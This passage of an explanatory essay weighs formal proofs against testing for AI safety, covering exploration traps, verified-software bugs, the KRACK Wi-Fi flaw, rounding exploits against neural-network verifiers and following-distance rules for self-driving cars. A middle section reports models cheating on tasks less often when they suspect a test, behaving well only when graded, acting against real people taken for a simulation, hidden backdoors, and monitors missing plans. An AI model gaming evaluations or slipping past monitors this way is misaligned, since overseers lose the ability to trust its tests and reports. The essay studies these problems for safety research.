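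The proof shows that no way of choosing guarantees survival with a probability above one half in both worlds. This doesn't imply that any particular agent is in danger. To give a stronger guarantee, the designers have to rule out a world, assign a probability to each, or guarantee something other than survival.

### Traps

The fatal buttons are *traps*, actions whose harm cannot be undone, so nobody can safely learn about them by trying them. Much research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, rules out traps by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that an agent acting suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1. It can therefore recover from every mistake.

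Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption. An *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, in any world that a computer program could describe. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, since nothing it could do from there would be better. Although the standard is weak, they proved that any agent meeting it will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" roughly means that the agent no longer gets opportunities to do anything that could destroy it, which would be a huge loss of ability for a person or an autopilot.

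The proof for the stricter form of asymptotic optimality goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then gives it up for good, although the chance to try it keeps coming back.
2. There is a possible world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever.
3. In that world the agent would fall short forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
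4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every course of action, including any that might destroy it.
5. If each try destroys it with probability at least ε, it survives n tries with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1%, the chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and below 1% after 500. The theorem itself assumes that the real world offers no way to keep getting close to the highest reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the theorem's conclusion also holds for the asymptotically optimal agents known so far, even if the assumption is false.

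One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The danger comes from trying to do well in *every* possible world. An agent can avoid it by accepting that it may do badly in some worlds, as AIXI does. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers all computable worlds and weights them with a prior. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. AIXI starts with a probability of one half that the second action never gives a reward. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and further tries are no longer worth the lost reward. This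 is sensible only if the prior is sensible. A prior that gave more weight to worlds where people can fly might lead the same agent to jump from a height.

Cohen and colleagues propose another approach. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself, and instead lets a mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. For a flying agent, the mentor could be a human pilot, but this still requires an assumption, because someone has to trust the pilot not to cause a crash. Cohen and colleagues state this plainly, since there would otherwise be no point in handing over the exploring. Kosoy had earlier proved a similar result for simpler worlds, assuming that the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

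### Specifications for every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of world models. The two-button example shows that "the agent survives" cannot hold in all possible worlds. Nor can any other requirement about outcomes if meeting it requires opposite actions in two worlds that look the same to the agent.

Requirements on outputs can avoid assumptions about the world, at least for abstract programs. A sorting program's text and the rules of its language imply that it always returns its list in order, and this holds in both world A and world B. The same is true of the requirement that the valve controller never outputs a command for more than 0.5 litres a minute.

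A physical controller is different, as Fetzer argued about programs in general. In some possible world, radiation flips a bit in its memory and it outputs a request for 5 litres. If "all possible worlds" includes that one, the specification is false of the machine. Restricting the phrase to worlds in which the chip runs the program as written makes the specification true, but reintroduces an assumption about the chip.

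Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers might want this highest level for a system's sensors. Taken literally, this can't work, because sensors are physical. But a proof can cover every *reading* a sensor might give, true or false. The water tank proof does this by assuming the worst valve setting at every moment and never using the gauge after the start. Even random gauge readings for the next 20 minutes could not make the tank overflow in the model. The proof still depends on the starting level and the limits on the rain and the valve.

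Proofs over all possible worlds can remove some assumptions even when they can't remove all of them. A proof about a controller's output, for example, holds in any weather but still depends on the chip working correctly. Engineers can test thousands of chips under controlled conditions, which they can't do with the weather.

### What testing and training assume

As with the self-driving car, testing assumes that the test resembles real use, and even a small gap can matter. Suppose testers draw 3,000 situations at random from those an AI will meet, and it handles all of them safely. They can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of such situations. But if 1% of the situations in real use are of a kind the testers never drew, the AI could fail in all of them, so the bound for real use is about 1.1%. More tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

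Such gaps are common. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also hide a *backdoor* in it, a harmful response to a secret trigger, which can be extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. And powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before, so Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions in use will come to differ from those in testing.

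Another problem is that an AI may notice it is being tested, though this alone does not spoil the result. Testers need *evaluation invariance*, which the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes as how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. The AI company Anthropic examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

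In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

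*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted its performance substantially in the opposite direction. Some of the models seem to have failed because they guessed wrongly what the testers wanted.

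Developers might rely on the weaker assumption that a model is at least as safe in use as in testing. Hsu and Arnesen's results fit that assumption, but peralice's suggest that it can fail. Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a model acted against real people and seems to have taken them for part of a simulation.

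Alignment training, which rewards an AI for behaving as its developers want, has a similar weakness. Suppose one AI has learned to behave well and another has learned to behave well whenever someone is grading it. If both recognise when they are being trained, they produce the same record and get the same rewards. The developers can't tell from that record which AI they have, just as the agent can't tell which button is fatal. They have to assume that training favours the first AI or look for other evidence, for instance inside the network.

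Monitoring an AI while people use it reduces the need for tests to resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring works only if the monitor recognises harmful behaviour in time. The monitor is often another AI that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning, so it may miss a plan that appears in neither. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

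### Safe, and shown to be safe

Dalrymple and colleagues also infer that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system is safe, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. Whether this follows depends on whether "ensure" means making a system safe or showing that it is safe.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) calls a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim and *trusted* if people assume it is safe. People may not trust a safe system because the available theory and tests are too weak to establish its safety, and they may trust an unsafe one because the tests were incomplete or the theory was wrong.

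If "ensure" means making a system safe, the inference fails. An agent that presses right in world A survives, although nobody could have shown beforehand that it would. Most of the bridges built in the 1870s stood for at least a decade, although the theory of the time was too weak for engineers to predict which ones would. Developers could likewise build a safe AI by a method that works for reasons they don't understand. Others would be taking a risk by relying on it, but it might turn out to be safe.

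The inference is much more plausible if "ensure" means showing that a system is safe. Showing that an action is harmless requires an argument about its consequences, and the premises of that argument amount to a rough model of the world. But the model need not be mathematical. Patients have good reason to trust a surgeon who has done a thousand successful operations, even though nobody can write down equations for the surgeon's judgement. They assume that the next operation will be like the earlier ones, and people who rely on testing make the same sort of assumption.

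The inference holds if a "world model" is any set of beliefs about how things will go, but testers have world models in that sense too, so the inference gives no reason to prefer proofs to tests. If a "world model" is the mathematical object that a verifier needs, the surgeon is a counterexample. Advocates of formal guarantees could reply that track records are useless for harms that must not happen even once, since nobody can collect a thousand examples of a superintelligent AI behaving well before the first such AI acts. That is a good reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that something better exists.

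### Which assumptions are weaker

If every strategy needs assumptions, the practical question is how strategies compare. Comparing the worlds in which each strategy works is more useful than counting its assumptions. Strategy S needs weaker assumptions than strategy T if S works in every world where T works, and in some others too.

The two water tank designs are easy to compare. With the valve limited to 0.5 litres a minute, the tank won't overflow within 20 minutes if rain adds no more than 2 litres a minute. With a limit of 0.25 litres a minute, it can take up to 2.25 litres of rain a minute over the same period. The second design is safe whenever the first is, and also in some heavier rain, but it fills more slowly.

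Usually neither set of worlds contains the other. A controller that passed its tests in ten years of real weather may cope with blocked pipes that the modellers forgot, if pipes got blocked during that time. But it may fail in a storm heavier than any on record, which the modellers might have allowed for. Using both methods can help, but only if either one could prevent the harm alone.

Assumptions also differ in whether something tends to make them less reliable. Proving a theorem about rain doesn't affect how heavily it rains. But an assumption that an AI cannot recognise tests tends to become less reliable as AI improves, and the rise in Anthropic's audit figures suggests that this is already happening. Mentee's assumption about its mentor falls between these two. Pilots don't become less careful because an AI is watching them, but an AI that flies in unfamiliar ways may get into situations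 the pilot has no experience of.

By this standard, proofs about components such as chips and kernels do fairly well, as long as the AI cannot tamper with them. Testing does worse for AI than for bridges, because an AI may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A proof that relies on a detailed model of human behaviour could easily do worse than either component proofs or testing. So although any strategy that promises an outcome rests on assumptions, some strategies meet this standard better than others.

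### Limits on proof itself

All these difficulties come from not knowing enough about the world, so unlimited computing power would not help the agent with its two buttons. Proof also has limits that would remain even if the world model were perfect. For example, no amount of knowledge about the world would give anyone an algorithm that can judge every program.

Panigrahy and Sharan give a neat example. Let A be an AI system that says whether a given program always stops, and may answer "don't know". They build a program G that first asks A about G itself. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can't answer that G always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. It has to give another answer, and then G does stop. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never say so. (This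 version takes for granted that A always answers and never answers at random. The full proof doesn't need that.)

They define an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that has some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. G is such a problem, so no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI in their sense. They prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks.

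The result depends mostly on the definition of AGI, under which failing on one contrived program is enough to disqualify a system. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could avoid the conflict. The result also poses little problem for safety, since A remains safe by answering "don't know", and a second system that trusted A could certify G.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that an AI cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. It starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). A verifier can check any one finite machine by going through all its states, although there may be too many to check in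 practice (chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions). But by a theorem of Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in *all* finite machines.

The paper then considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions on how they do this, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next version will still be safe. If a second AI supervises the first, the same question arises about the supervisor.

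The cited theorems are correct, but they apply to verifiers that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A developer needs a proof for only one program, and can write that program to be easy to verify. The developers of seL4, for example, verified their kernel despite Rice's theorem. A gatekeeper can also reject anything it cannot prove safe, so it never has to decide the hard cases.

Part of the paper also treats verifiers as if they could only observe behaviour. It shows that a verifier which looks at finitely many inputs at each stage can approve a system that misbehaves on all the others. This is a fair criticism of testing. But a verifier can read the code instead, so the paper is wrong to claim that any verifier that finishes in finite time has this limitation. For example, the proof that zlib returns the original data is finite and covers files of every possible length.

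Gumbau Mezquita says that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and lists several ways around the results, each with a drawback. For example, a developer could allow only a few kinds of self-modification, or make the AI attach a proof to each change and wait until a verifier has checked it. Suppose an AI starts out safe and may replace itself only with a version that comes with a proof of safety. If the program checking these proofs is correct and never changes, every later version also meets the specification in the model. But the AI will sometimes have to pass up a safe improvement because nobody has found a proof.

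## Are written assumptions less often wrong?

An AI that changes itself only when it has a proof is no safer than the specification and world model behind that proof. Advocates of formal guarantees hope that written assumptions will be more reliable than unwritten ones, because outsiders can challenge them. Engineers have been attaching proofs to software for many years, so there is some record of which assumptions failed. That record comes mostly from databases, Wi-Fi and image classifiers, which need much simpler world models than a power grid does.

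### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers so that it keeps running if one of them crashes. The computers have to agree on the order of events, although messages between them may arrive late, twice or not at all. The protocols for doing this are hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved such code correct. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data and is designed to show no effect without its cause, so a user who can read a reply can also read the message it answers.

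Each proof relies on a *trusted base*, everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the verifier, the operating system and the hardware. In these systems it also includes a *shim layer*, a thin layer of ordinary code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, worked out what each system assumed, and tried to make the assumptions fail. They wrote a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages, cuts off disk writes halfway and produces operating-system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they did the same with bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

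| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when only part of it came |
| Specification | 2 | One of Chapar's checks tested something that was always true at that point in the program |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported success, even for a program that asserted a falsehood |
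| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for them in a study that took more than eight months. They attribute the result to redundancy. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a bug, but a proved component can violate its proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it.

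The shim layer has no such protection. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, and some lost data or returned wrong answers. All 11 were in Verdi and Chapar, and none were in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code.

Some of the assumptions that failed had been written down. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, and its developers replied to the bug reports that the guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold. But their own shim layer violated this assumption, because it sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could restore old data, so that a user saw a reply without the request that had prompted it.

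Other assumptions did not appear in the proof. Verdi's recovery code treated any saved file that would not open as nonexistent, so a temporary shortage of memory could make a server restart as if it had never stored anything. In another case, code generated from proved code ran out of memory and crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover how much memory the program would use.

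IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The program did ensure this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the technical term for their guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Even experts can misunderstand a written specification, though this disagreement was easy to settle once someone noticed it.

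### Whether verified software does better

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. This supports the view that proofs prevent the errors they are meant to prevent.

It does not show that verified systems have fewer bugs overall, and Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare the totals. The unverified systems were large products with many features and users, while the verified ones were research prototypes. The bugs in the products came from issue trackers, whereas the researchers had spent months hunting for bugs in the prototypes. Derek Jones raised a further objection on a mailing list about safety-critical systems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), he argued that the useful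 question is which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. Answering it would require comparing verified systems with systems whose developers spent the same effort on testing or review.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, allow a slightly fairer comparison. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 compilers, one of them verified, that found more than 325 bugs. The verified compiler, CompCert, had 11, while the other ten averaged about 31 each. The same people looked for bugs in all of them, but the compilers may have differed in size and in what they were designed to do.

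None of these studies counts the assumptions that held. To show that written assumptions are wrong less often, we would need to know how many written and unwritten assumptions each system makes, and what share of each kind turned out to be false. Unwritten assumptions are hard to count because people usually discover one only when it fails.

### The Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure

WPA2, a standard that billions of people have relied on, encrypts the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi router. When a device joins the network, it and the router exchange four messages, known as the *handshake*, to agree on a secret key. In 2005, five researchers analysed the handshake and concluded that the key stays secret even if an attacker alters and repeats messages. The cryptography blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) calls this good, important work and says the proof seems correct.

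Other researchers had proved that the encryption itself is secure, provided that a device never repeats a *nonce*, the number it combines with the key to encrypt a message. Vanhoef (2017) reports in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that for more than a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password.

Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could read the traffic after all. A WPA2 device counts nonces upwards from the moment it *installs* the key, or starts using it. Because radio messages sometimes get lost, the standard lets the router resend part of the handshake. A device that received the same message twice would install the same key twice and restart its count, so nonces would repeat. This could happen by accident where there was radio interference, and an attacker could cause it deliberately.

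Neither proof was wrong. Let K be "the key stays secret", N "no nonce repeats" and S "the traffic stays secret". Researchers had proved

$$K \qquad \text{and} \qquad (K \wedge N) \Rightarrow S$$

but S does not follow from these without N, and nobody had proved N. The model of the handshake did not include the installation of a key at all, so it could not show that a device might install one twice.

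The proofs about encryption stated N as an assumption, so any reader could have asked what ensured it. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and the answer was in a different part of it. The proof about that part dealt with another question. Writing an assumption down therefore does little good if nobody is responsible for checking it against the rest of the system. This matters for AI because a guarantee about a power grid or a vehicle would presumably combine many separate proofs in the same way.

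The official requirements had the same gap. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* reports that models of vulnerable devices violated none of the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires of the handshake. A manufacturer could have proved that a device had every required property, and the device would still have been open to the attack.

Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading the code of an operating system, not by examining a proof. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

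Formal methods were more useful for the repair. Vanhoef and Piessens first proposed fixes that they justified only by informal argument, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that bypassed both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to represent these attacks. The model included key installation, resent messages and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. It also dropped the usual assumption that encryption is perfect and let the attacker learn from repeated nonces.

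Without the fixes, they found the known attacks in their model. With some of the later fixes, they proved that the keys stay secret against every attack the model allows, including many that nobody had tried. The project took about 12 person-months. Once people knew which assumption had failed, they could put it into the model, and the new proof is better evidence than the informal arguments that had just proved inadequate. The new model still leaves things out, and one of those could contain another flaw.

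### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Proofs about neural networks have depended on a much simpler false assumption. A common goal is to prove *robustness*, which means that small enough changes to an input never change the network's answer. For example, a verifier might certify that an image classifier still labels an image as a stop sign after any change that alters each pixel by at most a set amount.

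Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step. Suppose a controller raises an alarm if 0.1 + 0.2 is greater than 0.3. In exact arithmetic the alarm never sounds, but on most computers it does, because the sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Neural networks do huge numbers of such sums, so rounding can put an input near the border between two answers on the wrong side.

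Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can make verification unsound. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a verifier's claim of robustness, and used it on a *complete* verifier, which is designed to settle every case. They also showed how to construct a network that makes an incomplete verifier give a wrong result. Someone could therefore exploit the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the computer's to get an unsafe network approved.

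Such failures do not require unusual starting images. Jia and Rinard's attack started from synthetic images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples for unaltered images from the test data, each within the distance that the verifier had certified as safe for that image.

The remedy is to model the rounding exactly or over-approximate it. With *interval arithmetic*, for instance, a verifier computes a range sure to contain each result, such as "between 0.2999 and 0.3001", and certifies the network only if every value in the range is acceptable. The ranges tend to widen with each step, which can cause false alarms. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* also notes that verifiers built for one number format may not work for *quantized* networks, which store numbers more coarsely to save memory. An engineer who compresses a network after verifying it may therefore lose the guarantee.

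Inaccurate rounding should be among the easiest model errors to correct, because engineers know exactly how computers round and can repair the verifiers without learning anything new about the world. Yet Jia and Rinard found that many verifiers modelled rounding inaccurately, without a thorough discussion of the possible consequences. Mathematicians probably do not think of exact arithmetic as an assumption.

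### A mathematical parallel

Mathematicians also prove conditional statements, and in October 2026 one of their most widely used conditions turned out to be false. No physical system was at stake, so this is only a parallel, but it shows unusually clearly the effect that naming an assumption can have.

The condition concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of simple constraints. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c above zero. A better method could lower the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

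Nobody could prove the hypothesis. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Gasarch, 2026), published after the refutation, includes material from a draft written about two years earlier. In that draft, Gasarch wrote that the main reason for believing such hypotheses was that many people had looked for faster methods without success. He added that this was not mathematical evidence. Researchers still used the hypothesis to prove results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem has no fast solution".

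An OpenAI model then found a method for 3-SAT that takes at most

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, apart from a smaller factor. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. But as Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, points out, the results derived from it need not be false. "If the hypothesis is true, problem X is hard" is still a valid theorem, just as the proof about the water tank is still valid after a storm. X may be hard for some other reason. The new method gives no faster solution to the travelling salesman problem, for example, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

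Because the theorems stated the hypothesis, researchers could tell at once which ones had lost their support, and could look for a replacement hypothesis. Gasarch suggests a weaker one, that 3-SAT needs more than $2^{n^c}$ steps for some c between 0 and 1, which might support weaker versions of the old results.

The hypothesis had a name but was still false, and researchers relied on it for 27 years. They were lucky that the error had no practical effect. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But a false assumption about rain or radio messages can do harm on the day it fails, before anyone can trace the consequences.

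### Where errors remain when proofs are cheap

When AI writes proofs easily and software checks them, the errors that remain are mostly in specifications and assumptions. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, of which 80 are in code that a proof could cover and 20 come from its specification and assumptions. Verification removes the 80, so the other 20 go from 20% of the bugs to 100%, although their number hasn't changed. But if easier proofs lead a company to build ten such programs instead of one, its reviewers have 200 of these errors to find.

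In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) expects specifications to become the main bottleneck for reliable software. His first example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. An AI could write either program and prove it correct against a matching specification, but only the user can say which specification is right.

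Experts also miss errors in specifications. Lahiri describes one that an AI had written for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain no repeats, and required for every x that

$$x \in \text{result} \;\Rightarrow\; x \in a \wedge x \in b$$

where a and b are the two lists. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty result contains nothing that could break the rule. The arrow has to point both ways, so that everything the lists share must also appear in the result.

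An automated check found the mistake. It starts from examples with known answers, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, which share 2 and 3. A good specification should accept the right answer and reject altered ones, such as the empty list. The share of altered answers it rejects measures how much it rules out. Across the whole set, this kind of check found three specifications the experts had rated wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

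Fonseca and colleagues had used a similar idea on IronFleet. Their tool makes random changes to a program and checks whether it still passes verification. On three of IronFleet's functions, it needed on average between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection against duplicate requests but still passed verification. Developers can run such a tool without knowing in advance what their specification omits, but someone still has to judge whether each change that passes matters.

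Asking users the right questions can help too. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and it relied on tests rather than proofs.

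These methods work because users are the authority on what they want. A user can say whether a list should keep one copy of each number, but not whether a network will duplicate messages or how hard it will rain next year. Nobody has that authority over facts about the world, so engineers have to find them out by measurement, which Dickson expected to remain a bottleneck.

### Whether a proof makes people look elsewhere

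De Millo and colleagues feared in 1979 that the word "VERIFIED" would make programmers careless. But a proof could equally well direct attention to what it leaves out, and Fonseca and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. All 16 bugs in their study lay where proved code met something unproved, in parts that were typically only a few hundred lines long. Their test tools detect 13 of the 16 by checking only those parts, whereas testers of an ordinary system would have had to search all of it. The developers had fixed or confirmed nearly all of the bugs by the time the study was published.

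Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reaches a similar conclusion about code without a machine-checked proof. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification that other programmers work from. Antithesis, which sells software testing, found bugs in several implementations based on it. The company thinks there would have been vastly more without the specification, but says the code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions. The first claim is a guess, since nobody has built the same systems without the specification.

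KRACK, the Wi-Fi attack, is the best example of how a proof might delay the discovery of a flaw. Twelve years passed between the proof about the WPA2 handshake and the discovery of the flaw, and the proof was one reason experts thought the handshake was secure. But this is weak evidence that the proof caused the delay, because flaws can also survive for years in protocols that nobody has proved anything about, and no one has measured whether researchers examined WPA2 less closely because of the proof.

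People stop reading proofs once software has checked them. In a dialogue loosely based on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow and Gasarch admit that neither has read the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean. That is reasonable, because mathematicians have studied the statement of the hypothesis for more than 150 years and know what it means. People still need to check that the statement in Lean matches the intended one. Szeider did this for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He did not check the proof himself, but he confirmed that the statement checked in Lean was the intended result with a slightly weaker bound.

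Readers will not have had 150 years to find errors in a new specification for an AI system. If proofs take less work and the people who used to check them spend that time testing assumptions, as DARPA's red team did with the helicopter, systems should become safer. If their employers use the time to start the next product instead, wrong assumptions could survive longer than before. There are examples of both in the record of verified software, but no study has yet compared what two teams miss when one has a budget for proofs and the other has the same budget for tests.

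## Can a model be both true and useful?

The surest way to avoid a false assumption in a world model is to rule nothing out. If the model of the water tank allowed any rate of rainfall, no storm could prove it wrong, but no tank could be verified as safe. A model without rain would let almost any tank pass, but it would be false as soon as it rained. Anyone who writes a world model has to choose assumptions between these extremes, and in some domains there may be no choice that is both safe to rely on and strong enough to prove anything useful.

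### A following distance with a proof

Engineers have studied this trade-off most closely in automated driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. It cannot guarantee that it won't be hit, whatever it does. They write that a rule against entering that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot", since every busy motorway leads to it. A model which assumes that other drivers may do anything their cars can do would therefore rule out almost every journey.

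The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their proposal, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), changes both the model and the specification. In the model, other drivers may do anything within the limits that a careful driver would allow for. The specification requires only that the car never *cause* an accident, a weaker requirement than never being in one. Both ideas come from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

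RSS turns this duty into five rules, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = \max\left( \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},\ 0 \right)$$

where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds;
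- $b_r$ is the least it will brake once it has responded;
- $b_f$ is the hardest the front car will brake;
- $\max(x, 0)$ means x, or zero if x is negative.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is speeding up when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's own stopping distance. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The gap must be

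$$15 + 0.25 + \frac{31^2}{12} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 39 \text{ metres}$$

The proof relies on the front car being able to brake harder than the rear car. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap can then only shrink until both cars have stopped, so the gap only needs checking at the start and at the end. A car that obeys RSS must respond whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since no collision can happen during any such episode, none can happen on the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule for following another car is safe. Its model leaves the control choices nondeterministic, so the proof covers every way of driving within the limits.

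Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these limits trade truth against usefulness. Raising $b_f$ makes the model wrong less often, because fewer front cars can brake harder than that, but the car behind has to drive more cautiously. If the limit is infinite, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. The table shows the effects of some choices if every car were 5 metres long and kept the required gap at 30 m/s.

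| Assumption changed | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 m | 2,450 |
| Front car can brake at 9.8 m/s² | 49 m | 1,980 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 95 m | 1,080 |
| Own braking may be only 4 m/s² (wet road) | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Own braking may be only 2 m/s² (snow) | 199 m | 530 |

A wrong choice in the other direction is dangerous. If a car keeps the 39-metre gap on a road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit the front one at about 64 km/h.

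### When the road changes the numbers

A wet road weakens the front car's braking too, so the car behind should need less of a gap. If both cars' braking is cut by a third, 51 metres is enough instead of 79. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain why a proof can't rely on this. An emergency stop depends on the grip under each tyre, not the average grip over a kilometre of road. The front car might brake on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

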